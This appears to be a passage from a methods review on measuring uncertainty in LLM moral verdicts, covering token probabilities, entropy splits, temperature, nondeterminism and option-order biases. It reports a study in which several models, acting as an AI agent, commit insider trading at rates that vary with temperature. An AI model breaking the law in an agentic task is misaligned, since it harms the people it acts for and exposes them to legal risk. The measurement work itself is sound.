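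Guo and colleagues show how a model can answer the wrong question. Their prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. Qwen3-4B wrote "A" and then "50", so it answered the quoted question before making its forecast. At the first position, the five numbers typically had a combined probability of a few parts in a quadrillion. Rescaling those probabilities to sum to 1 still produced a forecast, but it was no better than chance at distinguishing questions the reader got right from those it got wrong.

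With the prefill "Out of 100 such readers, about", the median option mass rose above one half for all nine models tested. For three Qwen3 models, the average chance of ranking a correctly answered question above a wrongly answered one rose from 49 to 62 percent. It is easy to make the same mistake with moral questions, for example by quoting a dilemma with its options and then asking how many people would choose the first one, or how confident the model is.

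A reading can be informative even when option mass is low. Guo and colleagues also tested a method that reads whether a model considers an answer "True" or "False". On a trivia test, these two words typically held less than a ten-millionth of the probability, but their relative probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones 86 percent of the time. Checking this requires an answer key, which moral questions lack, so for those questions it is safer to treat readings with low option mass as missing. Guo and colleagues set the threshold at one half.

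### Confidence in 32 open models

*Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2025) is the largest application of this procedure to moral questions so far. It uses scenarios based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The researchers generated 1,000 scenarios for each of nine dimensions: number of people, age, fitness, gender, social status, species, passengers or pedestrians, obeying or breaking the law, and swerving or staying on course. They ran all 9,000 through 32 open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi, Mistral and Vicuna families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

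Each prompt described two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", and asked which was better. Kwon and colleagues started the model's answer with "Case" and read the scores for "1" and "2" as the next token. These two tokens held 0.984 of the probability on average, with a spread of 0.028 between models, so the readings easily pass the option mass test. Kwon and colleagues measured confidence as the squared difference between the two probabilities, so a 0.77/0.23 split has a confidence of 0.29 and a 0.95/0.05 split has 0.81.

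Confidence varied more between models than between moral dimensions. Most Gemma models were highly confident and most Llama models much less so, whatever the scenario was about, though the confidence of a few models, such as Qwen3-0.6B, varied a lot between dimensions. People's choices in the original experiment strongly favoured saving more lives but were close to evenly divided on whether the car should swerve. Most models were about equally confident on both dimensions.

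This suggests that much of the measured confidence reflects a general property of the model, perhaps a result of its training, and only some of it is a response to the moral question. Raw confidence therefore doesn't reliably show that a dilemma is harder for one model than for another. Comparing a model's entropy on a dilemma with its own entropy on clear cases is safer. Label bias could also contribute to a model's confidence.

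### Splitting the entropy

Kwon and colleagues split the entropy into two parts. Let p be the probability of one of the two answers in a given scenario, H(p) the entropy of that split, and E an average over scenarios. Then:

total entropy = H(E[p])

conditional entropy = E[H(p)]

mutual information = H(E[p]) − E[H(p)]

Three invented models show what the parts measure.

| Probability of sparing the younger group | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
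|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every scenario | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 in half the scenarios, 0.01 in the others | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 in every scenario | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The model in the first row is undecided every time, while the model in the second row is almost certain every time but gives a verdict that depends on the details. Both have a total entropy of 1 bit, so total entropy doesn't distinguish indecision from sensitivity to the case. Conditional entropy measures how unsure a model is about individual cases, but it is an average, so it could obscure a few very hard cases among many easy ones. Mutual information measures how much the verdict varies with the case.

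The result also depends on how the analyst records the answers. *Dropouts in Confidence* uses the probabilities of "Case 1" and "Case 2". If the younger group appears equally often in each position, a model that always spares them will choose "Case 1" half the time. If answers are recorded by case number, the model in the third row would therefore get the figures in the second row, and a completely rigid moral rule could produce high mutual information.

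### Adding noise

The same study added noise to the models' calculations using dropout, which sets a random share of the attention weights to zero. These weights determine how much each earlier token influences the current one. Developers normally use dropout only in training, but Kwon and colleagues applied it while the models were answering, at rates of 5 and 10 percent. On average, total entropy and mutual information rose, while conditional entropy hardly changed.

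Conditional entropy did not change, so on average the models were about as sure of their individual verdicts as before. This is evidence against Kwon and colleagues' description of the effect as reducing overconfidence. The variation between scenarios did increase, but some of that increase may come from the noise itself, because dropout disturbs each scenario differently and mutual information includes variation from any cause.

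Researchers could use dropout to study a single case by running the same scenario many times with different weights removed. The formulas would then average over those runs, and the mutual information would show how much the verdict depends on which weights are removed. Kwon and colleagues mention this kind of mutual information, but the figures they report average over scenarios instead.

They also measured how closely the models matched human preferences. For this they used a separate set of 10,000 scenarios and the models' sampled text answers, so the comparison doesn't use the token probabilities at all. They estimated how strongly each of the nine dimensions affected a model's choices, did the same for the human data, and calculated the distance between the two sets of nine numbers:

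L₂ = √Σ(human effect − model effect)²

With 10 percent dropout, Llama-3.1-70B's distance from human preferences fell from 0.703 to 0.550. Of the 32 models, 24 moved closer to human preferences, 7 moved further away and one stayed the same. Qwen3-1.7B improved the most, from 1.808 to 1.300, but it was still much further away than Llama-3.1-70B without dropout. Models whose mutual information rose more tended to move closer.

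Much of this improvement could come from noise weakening strong preferences. The human figures are averages over people who disagree, so many of the figures are moderate. Suppose being young raises a character's chance of being spared by 20 percentage points in the human data and by 90 points in a model's answers. If coin flips replaced a quarter of the model's answers, the effect of being young on those answers would shrink to 67.5 points, and the gap from the human data would fall from 70 points to 47.5. The model would look more human without being more sensitive to the moral considerations. The natural control is to replace a share of the original answers with coin flips and see whether that produces the same improvement.

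Coin flips can't fully explain at least one result, because they can weaken a preference but not reverse it. Qwen3-8B tended to save the smaller group without dropout and shifted to saving the larger one with it. In a blind test on 100 answers from Qwen3-1.7B, three annotators' choices were also closer to the version with dropout. Kwon and colleagues caution that dropout doesn't guarantee better alignment, and that it made the match worse on some dimensions, including age and species.

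Even a perfect match with human averages wouldn't show that a model was appropriately unsure. If 60 percent of people would swerve, each of them may still be certain. A model that swerves in 60 percent of cases reproduces the proportion, but we can't tell from this how it weighed any one case.

### Models that don't expose probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can read every token's score, which is why most of the studies above use open models. Commercial providers return fewer scores. OpenAI's interface, for example, has returned them for at most the 20 most probable tokens. In *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, GPT-4o's answer labels were consistently among those 20, but the researchers could not get usable probabilities from Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 or the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1.

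If an option is missing from the list, its probability is at most that of the last token listed. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* gives missing options that value, which slightly overstates the uncertainty. An experimenter can instead compute the entropy twice, once with that value and once with zero. If "A" has 0.97, "B" is missing and the last token has 0.0002, the entropy lies between 0 and 0.003 bits, so the choice of value hardly matters. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) assigns all the unlisted probability to an "other" category, so that the total is 1. For moral questions it is best to report that category separately, since it may contain refusals and introductory phrases.

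Access to log-probabilities is even more limited for the newest models. *GPT 5.2 not working with reusable prompts in responses api*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's guidance that GPT-5.2 supports them only with its reasoning effort set to "none". Requests for them fail with any other setting. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and *Model guidance* pages, neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-6.1 Sol has that setting, so if the same rule applies to them, their log-probabilities are unavailable. Even when a reasoning model provides probabilities, its chain of thought may have determined the verdict before the answer token.

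Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists log-probabilities among the settings that its version of OpenAI's interface ignores. Because the interface ignores most unsupported settings without an error message, a script may seem to work but return no probabilities. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 and later models don't accept prefilling either. For models like these, researchers have to estimate the verdict distribution by counting answers over repeated runs.

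## Sampling repeated verdicts and setting the temperature

The share of repeated runs that end in a given verdict estimates the probability of that verdict under the decoding settings used. The estimate generally gets more accurate with more runs. Changing the settings can change the probability being estimated.

The runs also have to be independent, so each one needs a new conversation. Many programs accept a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. An experimenter who uses the same seed for 200 runs will usually get the same reply each time.

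### How many runs are enough

A small sample can easily miss a minority verdict. If a model refuses with probability p and otherwise assists, the chance that all N runs agree is pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ. For a model that splits 80/20, that chance is 52 percent with three runs, 33 percent with five and 11 percent with ten. Even for an evenly split model, it is 25 percent with three runs.

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) put 100 moral scenarios to five models, three times with reasoning on and three times with it off. Depending on the model and mode, verdicts varied across the three runs on zero to seven scenarios. If a model split 80/20 wherever it was undecided, three runs would produce differing verdicts on only 48 percent of those scenarios, so seven observed cases would imply about fifteen undecided ones. Three runs are too few to measure the spread of verdicts,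 and Madur uses them only as a check on noise.

The standard error of a share is its typical distance from the true probability:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

The 95 percent margin is about twice the standard error. For a split near one half, a margin of 10 percentage points requires about 96 runs and a margin of 5 requires about 384, since halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

When every run agrees, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is far too low. As a rule of thumb, after N identical verdicts, the other verdict could still have a probability of up to about 3/N, so a model that refuses in all twenty runs might still assist almost 15 percent of the time.

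Fewer runs are enough if the aim is only to find which verdict a model favors. *MM-MoralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on illustrated moral scenes, drawing five answers per question at a temperature of 1 and taking the most frequent one as the model's preference. If a model gives one of two verdicts 80 percent of the time, that verdict will be the majority among five answers 94 percent of the time. The figure falls to 68 percent if the model gives the verdict only 60 percent of the time. Five answers also limit the estimated shares to multiples of 20 percent.

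Entropy estimates from small samples are also too low on average. Chance can push the measured split closer to even or further from it, but entropy falls faster towards certainty than it rises towards an even split, so the underestimates outweigh the overestimates. The table gives the expected estimates for a model whose verdicts split 80/20, which has a true entropy of 0.72 bits.

| Runs | Chance that all agree (%) | Standard error of the share (points) | Average measured entropy (bits) | Average after correction (bits) |
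|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52 | 23 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 33 | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 11 | 13 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 1 | 9 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 100 | under 0.1 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The last column uses the Miller–Madow correction, which adds (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits, where K is the number of different verdicts in the sample and N is the number of runs. With two verdicts and ten runs, it adds 0.07 bits. It adds nothing to a unanimous sample, because K is then 1, so three runs that agree still give an estimate of 0 bits. It can also raise the estimate for an evenly split sample slightly above 1 bit.

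Sampling error can look like an effect of wording. Suppose an experimenter runs five paraphrases of a dilemma 100 times each and gets refusal rates of 44, 48, 50, 52 and 56 percent. The variance of these rates is 0.0020, and chance alone would produce about p(1 − p)/N = 0.0025, so there is no sign that the wording mattered. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) subtract the chance variance before they score a model's stability. Without that step, a model near an even split would seem less stable than one with a firm verdict, even if neither responded to the wording.

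For individual verdicts, the corresponding baseline is the noise floor, which is how often the verdict changes when someone runs the same prompt again. With two possible verdicts, it is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of either one. If a model gives one verdict 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, two runs will differ 32 percent of the time.

### Temperature and a two-way choice

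Temperature, T, divides every token's score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

For a choice between "A" and "B", dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm leaves

ln(p_A/p_B) = (z_A − z_B)/T

The left side is the log-odds. At T = 1 it equals the difference between the scores, and any other temperature divides that difference by T.

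An 80/20 split at T = 1 has odds of 4 to 1, log-odds of 1.39 and an entropy of 0.72 bits. At T = 0.4 the log-odds rise to 3.47, or odds of 32 to 1, so the split becomes 97/3 and the entropy falls to 0.20 bits. At T = 2 the log-odds fall to 0.69, or odds of 2 to 1, so the split becomes 67/33 and the entropy rises to 0.92 bits. The leading option is the same at every temperature, and an exact tie stays a tie. At T = 0.1 the odds are about a million to one, so the minority verdict would not appear in any practical number of runs.

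When the answer is a single token, anyone with access to the model's token scores can calculate the split between answers at any temperature from one pass. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, curves calculated this way agreed well with 50 repeated samples at each of three temperatures. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) sampled at T = 1 and then inferred the temperature from the samples, getting 1.00 for a Nemotron model and 0.90 for a Qwen model.

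### Cut-offs on unlikely tokens

Many interfaces have a second setting, top-p, which removes unlikely tokens before sampling. The program ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose total probability reaches the chosen value, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1.

With top-p at 0.75, an 80/20 split in favor of "A" becomes 100/0, because "A" reaches 0.75 on its own. Two hundred runs would then all return "A", and so would any further runs. A 74/26 split doesn't change, because it takes both options to reach 0.75, and its entropy stays at 0.83 bits. Of two models that barely differ, one can therefore appear completely certain and the other quite undecided.

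Temperature and cut-offs also interact. If the program applies the temperature first, T = 0.4 turns an 80/20 split between two verdicts into 97/3, and even a top-p of 0.95 then eliminates the minority verdict. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, so with k = 1 the program always picks the most likely one. Setting top-p to 1 and turning top-k off is best for measuring indecision, because it keeps every token available.

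### When text comes before the verdict

The temperature formula holds for a choice between two tokens. If the model writes out its reasons first, temperature also affects every token of the reasoning, which can change the argument the model is following by the time it reaches a verdict.

Suppose a model responding to the dying mother's case opens by discussing mercy in 60 percent of runs and the rule against killing in the other 40 percent. It assists in 55 percent of the runs that open with mercy and 5 percent of those that open with the rule. At T = 1, it assists in 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 35 percent of all runs. The table compares the formula's result for that 35/65 split with the result when temperature acts on both steps.

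| Temperature | Assists, according to the formula (%) | Assists, with temperature acting on both steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 37 |
| 1 | 35 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 42 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 65 |
| Close to 0 | 0 | 100 |

At low temperatures the model almost always opens with mercy and then takes the slightly likelier verdict, which is to assist. At T = 1 it refuses in 65 percent of runs. A run at temperature 0 may therefore give a verdict that the model rarely reaches at other settings. The same can happen without any reasoning if the model has several ways to phrase one verdict, because temperature acts on the probability of each phrasing rather than on their combined probability.

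### Why temperature 0 is not always deterministic

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs instead pick the token with the highest score at every step. Researchers call this greedy decoding. In theory, the same prompt then always produces the same reply.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why it often doesn't. Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Since that size depends on how busy the server is, a user who repeats a prompt can get slightly different scores. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed doesn't solve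 this, because a seed controls only the random draws.

The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used software that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. This software is slower. In a separate test, it took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

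Rounding changes a token only when the two highest scores are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small Qwen model's preferred token at 32,640 positions with inputs run alone and in batches of 32. The preferred token changed at 62 positions, all where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. In a choice between two letters, a gap that small means a split of about 51/49 or closer.

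Those results used float16, a 16-bit number format. In bfloat16, a coarser format, the disturbances were eight times as large, and the largest 0.1% of them could overturn a 59/41 split. In 32-bit precision, nothing changed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) likewise found almost no variation at 32-bit precision across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. A one-letter answer at temperature 0 is therefore fairly reproducible unless the model is close to evenly split. A long argument is much less reproducible, because it contains hundreds of choices and a near-tie at any of them can change the rest of the text.

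A quick check can easily miss the effect of batching on a model's output. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt gave the same greedy reply when run alone and in three kinds of batch, but in a batch of eight the reply changed from token 58 onwards. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no disturbance in 512-token texts at any batch size they tested. In 384-token texts, batches of 8 and 16 affected over half the positions, while batches of 32 affected none.

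### Measured effects on moral verdicts

Libert and colleagues tested temperature with a published scenario in which an AI agent has a chance to commit insider trading. They ran seven models 300 times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with top-p at 1.

| Model | How often it broke the law |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B | About 0 percent at every temperature |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 59 to 76 percent, falling slightly as temperature rose |
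| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3 percent at 0, rising to 53.3 percent at 0.6, then falling |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7 percent at 0, about 30 percent from 0.7 upwards |

The rate at which DeepSeek broke the law varied by 48 percentage points with temperature. It rarely did so at 0 but did so about half the time at 0.6, so a test at only one temperature could give a misleading result. The rate fell after 0.6, which doesn't fit the two-way formula, under which a minority verdict only becomes more frequent, approaching 50 percent, as the temperature rises.

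When Libert and colleagues repeated the 300 runs six times at a fixed temperature, the rates varied by 3 to 10 percentage points, and lowering the temperature didn't reduce the variation. At temperatures above 0, ordinary sampling error could account for most of it. For a rate near 50 percent, 300 runs have a standard error of 2.9 points, and the highest and lowest of six such samples are typically about 7 points apart. At temperature 0 there should be no sampling error, so each model's rate should be exactly 0 or 100 percent. But DeepSeek broke the law in 16 of 300 supposedly identical runs, or 5.3 percent.

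Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) concluded in an earlier paper, *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, that temperature had no substantial influence on models' moral choices. They gave four models 472 moral scenarios in Chinese and compared their choices at five temperatures from 0 to 1. Any two temperatures led a model to the same choice in at least 79 percent of scenarios, and in over 90 percent for GPT-3.5 and Ernie. Temperature had more influence on how firm the models said they were, on a scale from 1 to 3, with agreement between temperatures as low as 65 percent.

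This comparison can't separate the effect of temperature from ordinary variation between runs. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues asked each question three times, and ChatGLM made the same choice every time in only 56 percent of scenarios. With two options, that means two repeats agreed about 71 percent of the time on average, less often than its answers at different temperatures did. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* also has only one reply per prompt at each of six temperatures, and acknowledges that this can't show that temperature makes no difference.

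Averages over many questions can hide changes too. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, had 14 models respond to 88 dilemmas in the role of a teacher, and experts rated the level of moral reasoning in each reply. Temperature had little effect on the average rating. But the ratings covered only the reasoning, so a model could reverse its decision on many dilemmas and keep the same average. As temperature rose, the rate of harmful replies to manipulative prompts fell in some models and fluctuated in others.

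### What to report

For many recent models, the experimenter can't choose the temperature. According to LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many providers, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature or top-p other than the default. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k, and that OpenRouter ignores them. A temperature sweep of Claude Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter would therefore run without an error and appear to show that temperature has no effect. *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that the company's reasoning models generally don't accept these settings either, although GPT-5.2 does with reasoning off.

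Even when models have adjustable sampling settings, a study may be unable to use the same ones for every model. Madur ran Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen at temperature 0 but had to leave Claude and GPT-5.5 at their providers' defaults, partly because Anthropic's interface doesn't allow temperature 0 with extended reasoning. Anthropic also says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts a temperature or a top-p value, but not both.

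A paper that reports an entropy should state the temperature, the top-p and top-k values, the number of runs per prompt and the full system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's question). If the provider fixes the settings, writing "provider default" is better than assuming a temperature of 1. The paper should also give the dates of the runs and the exact model version, such as "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" rather than "Claude Sonnet", because a provider can change the model behind a general name.

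Entropies measured at different temperatures aren't comparable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled at 0.4. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), which found consistent preferences in 25 of 30 measurements on utilitarian dilemmas, used 0.5. Libert and colleagues used 0.7 for their main experiments, and Yan and colleagues used 1. A model that splits 80/20 on a one-letter answer at T = 1 would have entropies of 0.20, 0.32, 0.53 and 0.72 bits at those four temperatures. In principle, multiplying the log-odds by T converts a split back to its value at T = 1, but this works only for single-token verdicts, and only if the sample contains both verdicts. At T = 0.4, 20 runs of the 80/20 model would all agree 54 percent of the time, leaving no odds to convert.

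## Varying the wording and order of the options

Running one prompt many times measures the spread of verdicts for that prompt alone. In the invented readings of the dying mother's case, the model chose refusal with probability 0.95 when it was option A but only 0.65 when it was option B. Repeating the prompt in the first order would not have shown this difference. An experimenter has to ask the same question in several forms to find out how much of the spread comes from the form of the question.

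### The MoralChoice survey

MoralChoice introduced a way to vary the wording and order of the options in moral questions. Scherrer and colleagues built its scenarios around ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", "do not deceive" and "do your duty". For the 687 clear scenarios, GPT-4 wrote pairs of actions, one following a rule and the other breaking it. In one scenario, a lifeguard either watches the water or leaves to join friends. The researchers wrote 100 ambiguous scenarios by hand and had an older OpenAI model draft 2,000 more from those examples. After removing duplicates and incoherent scenarios, they had 680.

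They judged the ambiguity of these 680 scenarios themselves, and some look fairly clear. In one, the choice is between exposing an employer's use of banned pesticides and staying silent. A firm answer there isn't evidence that a model is overconfident.

The 28 models came from seven organisations and ranged from a Google model with 80 million parameters to GPT-4. Every scenario went to every model in three templates:

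- **A/B** lists the two actions and asks for a letter.
- **Repeat** lists them and asks the model to copy out the one it would do.
- **Compare** asks whether the model prefers the first action to the second, and requires "yes" or "no".

Presenting the actions in both orders brings the number of question forms to six. Each model answered each form 10 times for ambiguous scenarios and 5 times for clear ones, at a temperature of 1, for a total of 60 or 30 answers per scenario. Each prompt began with an instruction not to start the answer with "I cannot".

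Their measures start from the action likelihood, p_z(a), which is the probability that the model chooses action a in form z. Three further quantities combine the forms:

marginal action likelihood: p̄(a) = Σ w_z p_z(a)

average entropy per form: Σ w_z H(p_z)

question-form consistency: 1 − Σ w_z KL(p_z ‖ p̄)

Here w_z is the weight of form z, which was one sixth for each of the six forms. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_z(a) log₂(p_z(a)/p̄(a)), which is 0 when a form's distribution matches the average and grows as they move apart. With two actions, consistency ranges from 0 to 1.

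These measures separate two groups among the small models that seemed uncertain even about braking for a pedestrian. The three OpenAI models were confident within each question form but gave conflicting answers between forms, while the smallest Google and BigScience models were unsure in every form.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, text-davinci-003, Claude 1.3, Claude Instant 1.1, PaLM 2 and the open model Flan-T5-XL were fairly decided on the ambiguous scenarios. GPT-4, PaLM 2 and the two Claude models also agreed with one another. The action likelihoods of any two of these four had a correlation of at least 0.75, while none of the four had a correlation above 0.28 with any model in a second group, made up of open models and two from AI21 Labs. For example, all four would restrict movement on an island to contain a deadly virus. On whether to force a sick sister to take her medicine, though, GPT-4 strongly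 disagreed with the other three.

The four models evidently agreed because they were responding to the content of the scenarios, since any preference for the first option would have cancelled out when the researchers averaged the results from the two orders.

### Splitting the pooled entropy

The entropy of the pooled answers has two parts. Writing out the divergence for one form gives

KL(p_z ‖ p̄) = −H(p_z) − Σ p_z(a) log₂ p̄(a)

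When we average this over the forms, p_z(a) in the last term becomes p̄(a), so that term becomes H(p̄). Rearranging gives

H(p̄) = Σ w_z H(p_z) + Σ w_z KL(p_z ‖ p̄)

The pooled entropy is the average entropy within each form of the question plus the divergence between forms. Kwon and colleagues split entropy across scenarios in the same way, but here the split is across forms of a single scenario.

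| Model | Refuses when refusal is listed first | Refuses when refusal is listed second | Pooled entropy (bits) | Within forms | Between forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split in both orders | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Picks the first option 95% of the time | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| The mother's case | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

The first two models both have a pooled entropy of 1 bit, but for the second model, 0.71 bits of that comes from the order of the options. The remaining 0.29 bits isn't evidence of moral indecision either, since it only reflects the 5 percent of runs in which the model doesn't choose by position. Someone who saw only the pooled entropy would miss this and call both models undecided.

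Cut-offs for the two parts can mislead as well. MoralChoice treated a model as certain if its average entropy per form was below 0.7, and as consistent if its question-form consistency was above 0.6. A model with no moral preference that picks the first option 84 percent of the time scores 0.63 on both measures, so it would pass as certain and consistent. A bias toward "yes" has the same effect in the Compare template, because "yes" always endorses the action that comes first. The model's pooled entropy of 1 bit would still show that it has no preference. The seven decided models had an average pooled entropy of only about 0.7 bits, so they were not simply following the order of the options.

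Small samples also produce apparent divergence when the model's answers don't actually depend on the form. If a model is evenly split in all six forms, ten answers per form will produce an average divergence of about 0.06 bits by chance, and five answers will produce about 0.14. An experimenter can estimate this chance divergence by shuffling the answers among the forms and recalculating.

### Position bias and label bias

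Swapping the options in an A/B question changes both the position and the letter of each action, so a preference for the first line would look the same as a preference for the letter A. Zhou, Guo and colleagues, in *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* (2024), separated the two preferences by using three kinds of swap on the MoralChoice scenarios with 12 models. The table applies their method to the mother's case.

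| Version | First line | Second line | Model that always picks the first line | Model that always picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. Refuse | B. Assist | Refuses | Refuses |
| Actions swapped | A. Assist | B. Refuse | Assists | Assists |
| Letters swapped | B. Refuse | A. Assist | Refuses | Assists |
| Whole lines swapped | B. Assist | A. Refuse | Assists | Refuses |

Swapping only the letters makes a model that always chooses the same position look perfectly consistent, and swapping whole lines, letters included, does the same for a model that always chooses the same letter. Llama-2-13B tended to choose B whichever option it labeled, and its consistency on ambiguous scenarios differed by almost 80 percentage points between the two swaps.

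Consistency across the 12 models averaged 60.7 percent on ambiguous scenarios and 84.8 percent on clear ones. Choosing at random would give 50 percent. The biases therefore affect answers most in ambiguous scenarios, where an experimenter is looking for indecision, probably because a weak preference does little to counteract them.

Changing the option letters does not reliably make a model's answers more consistent. With C and D in place of A and B, GPT-3.5's consistency rose from 54 to 69 percent on ambiguous scenarios but fell from 78 to 43 percent on clear ones. Dropping the letters and asking the model to repeat its choice raised consistency to 72 percent on ambiguous scenarios and 97 percent on clear ones. Zhou and colleagues also propose a corrected consistency score, but it depends on a constant that they set to 0.1. Reporting the result for each swap avoids the need for such a constant.

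### Four influences on a yes-or-no answer

Yes-or-no questions bring in two more influences. A model that answers "no" to "Do you approve?" may reject the action, favour the word "no", favour whichever word the prompt prints last, or tend to reject any statement. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* separates these possibilities using 20 moral dilemmas on subjects such as sacrificing one person for others and assisted dying. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, run in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning, answered about 1.35 million prompts at a temperature of 1. The main results use 18 of the dilemmas because some models refused to answer the other two, which were about a vet.

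The study first measures a model's stance through ratings instead of yes-or-no questions. The model rates how acceptable each of the two courses of action is on scales with varied wording and direction, and the study subtracts one average rating from the other. The result runs from -1 to 1, where 0 means the model rates both courses equally.

The next step is to ask both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" about the same action. Answering "yes" to the first question or "no" to the second endorses the action. If p₁ is the probability of "yes" to the first question and p₂ is the probability of "no" to the second, the yes-no contrast is p₁ − p₂. The contrast is 0 for a model with a coherent stance and −1 for a model that always says "no".

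Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a contrast of -0.91 when the prompt ended "yes or no" and about -0.48 when it ended "no or yes". The average, -0.70, measures the model's bias toward the word "no", which remains whichever word comes last. Half the difference, -0.21, measures its bias toward the last option.

To distinguish a preference for a word from a preference for the answer it expresses, the study replaces "yes" and "no" with letters, as in "A for yes or B for no". It independently varies the letters, their order and whether the question uses "approve" or "oppose". If a model still leans toward the affirmative answer to both the approve and oppose questions, whichever letter stands for it, the study calls this verdict attachment.

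| Model | Reasoning | Yes-no contrast | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Off | -0.91 | -0.70 | -0.21 | 0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,000-token budget | -0.22 | -0.15 | -0.07 | -0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | -0.74 | -0.40 | -0.33 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Off | -0.32 | -0.22 | -0.09 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Maximum | -0.04 | -0.06 | 0.02 | -0.02 |
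| GPT-5.6 Luna | Off | -0.08 | -0.03 | -0.05 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | High | -0.09 | -0.02 | -0.08 | 0.22 |

Negative values mean a pull toward "no" or the last position. Rounding affects some sums. The Sonnet 4.5 figures without reasoning are less certain than the others, because about a fifth of its yes-or-no replies were unusable and its verdict attachment is based on only 11 dilemmas.

A check that used only the approve and oppose questions would rank Sonnet 4.5 last and Luna among the best, but Luna has the largest verdict attachment of any model, with a 95 percent interval from 0.27 to 0.58. Luna's near-zero contrast on those questions is puzzling, because a general preference for affirmative answers should also appear when the answer is the word "yes". Either a preference for the word "no" cancels it, or the preference for affirmative answers arises mainly when labels replace the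 words.

A follow-up experiment replaced "approve" and "oppose" with two complete questions, each proposing one of the two courses of action. Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.13, with an interval that included zero, and its word pull went from almost zero to -0.29. The yes-no contrasts of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 became larger. These components therefore describe a model's response to a particular way of reversing the question rather than fixed traits of the model.

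Still, 20 of the 23 configurations had at least one bias larger than 0.05 that differed from zero after a correction for the number of comparisons.

### Bias and decisiveness

A position bias changes the refusal rate less when the model strongly favours one verdict. In the mother's case, the log-odds of refusing are 2.94 with refusal listed first and 0.62 with refusal listed second. Their average, 1.78, is the model's leaning toward refusal, and half their difference, 1.16, is its bias toward the first option. If the leaning were 5, the same bias would produce refusal rates of 99.8 and 97.9 percent, and an experimenter might conclude that the model had no position bias. If the leaning were zero, the rates would be 76 and 24 percent.

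The yes-no study models this with

p = σ((θ ± m)/s)

where σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, θ is the stance from the ratings, and m is the size of the bias. The last quantity, s, is what the study calls decisiveness, though a smaller s means a more decisive model. When s is small, even a slight difference in ratings produces a nearly certain verdict.

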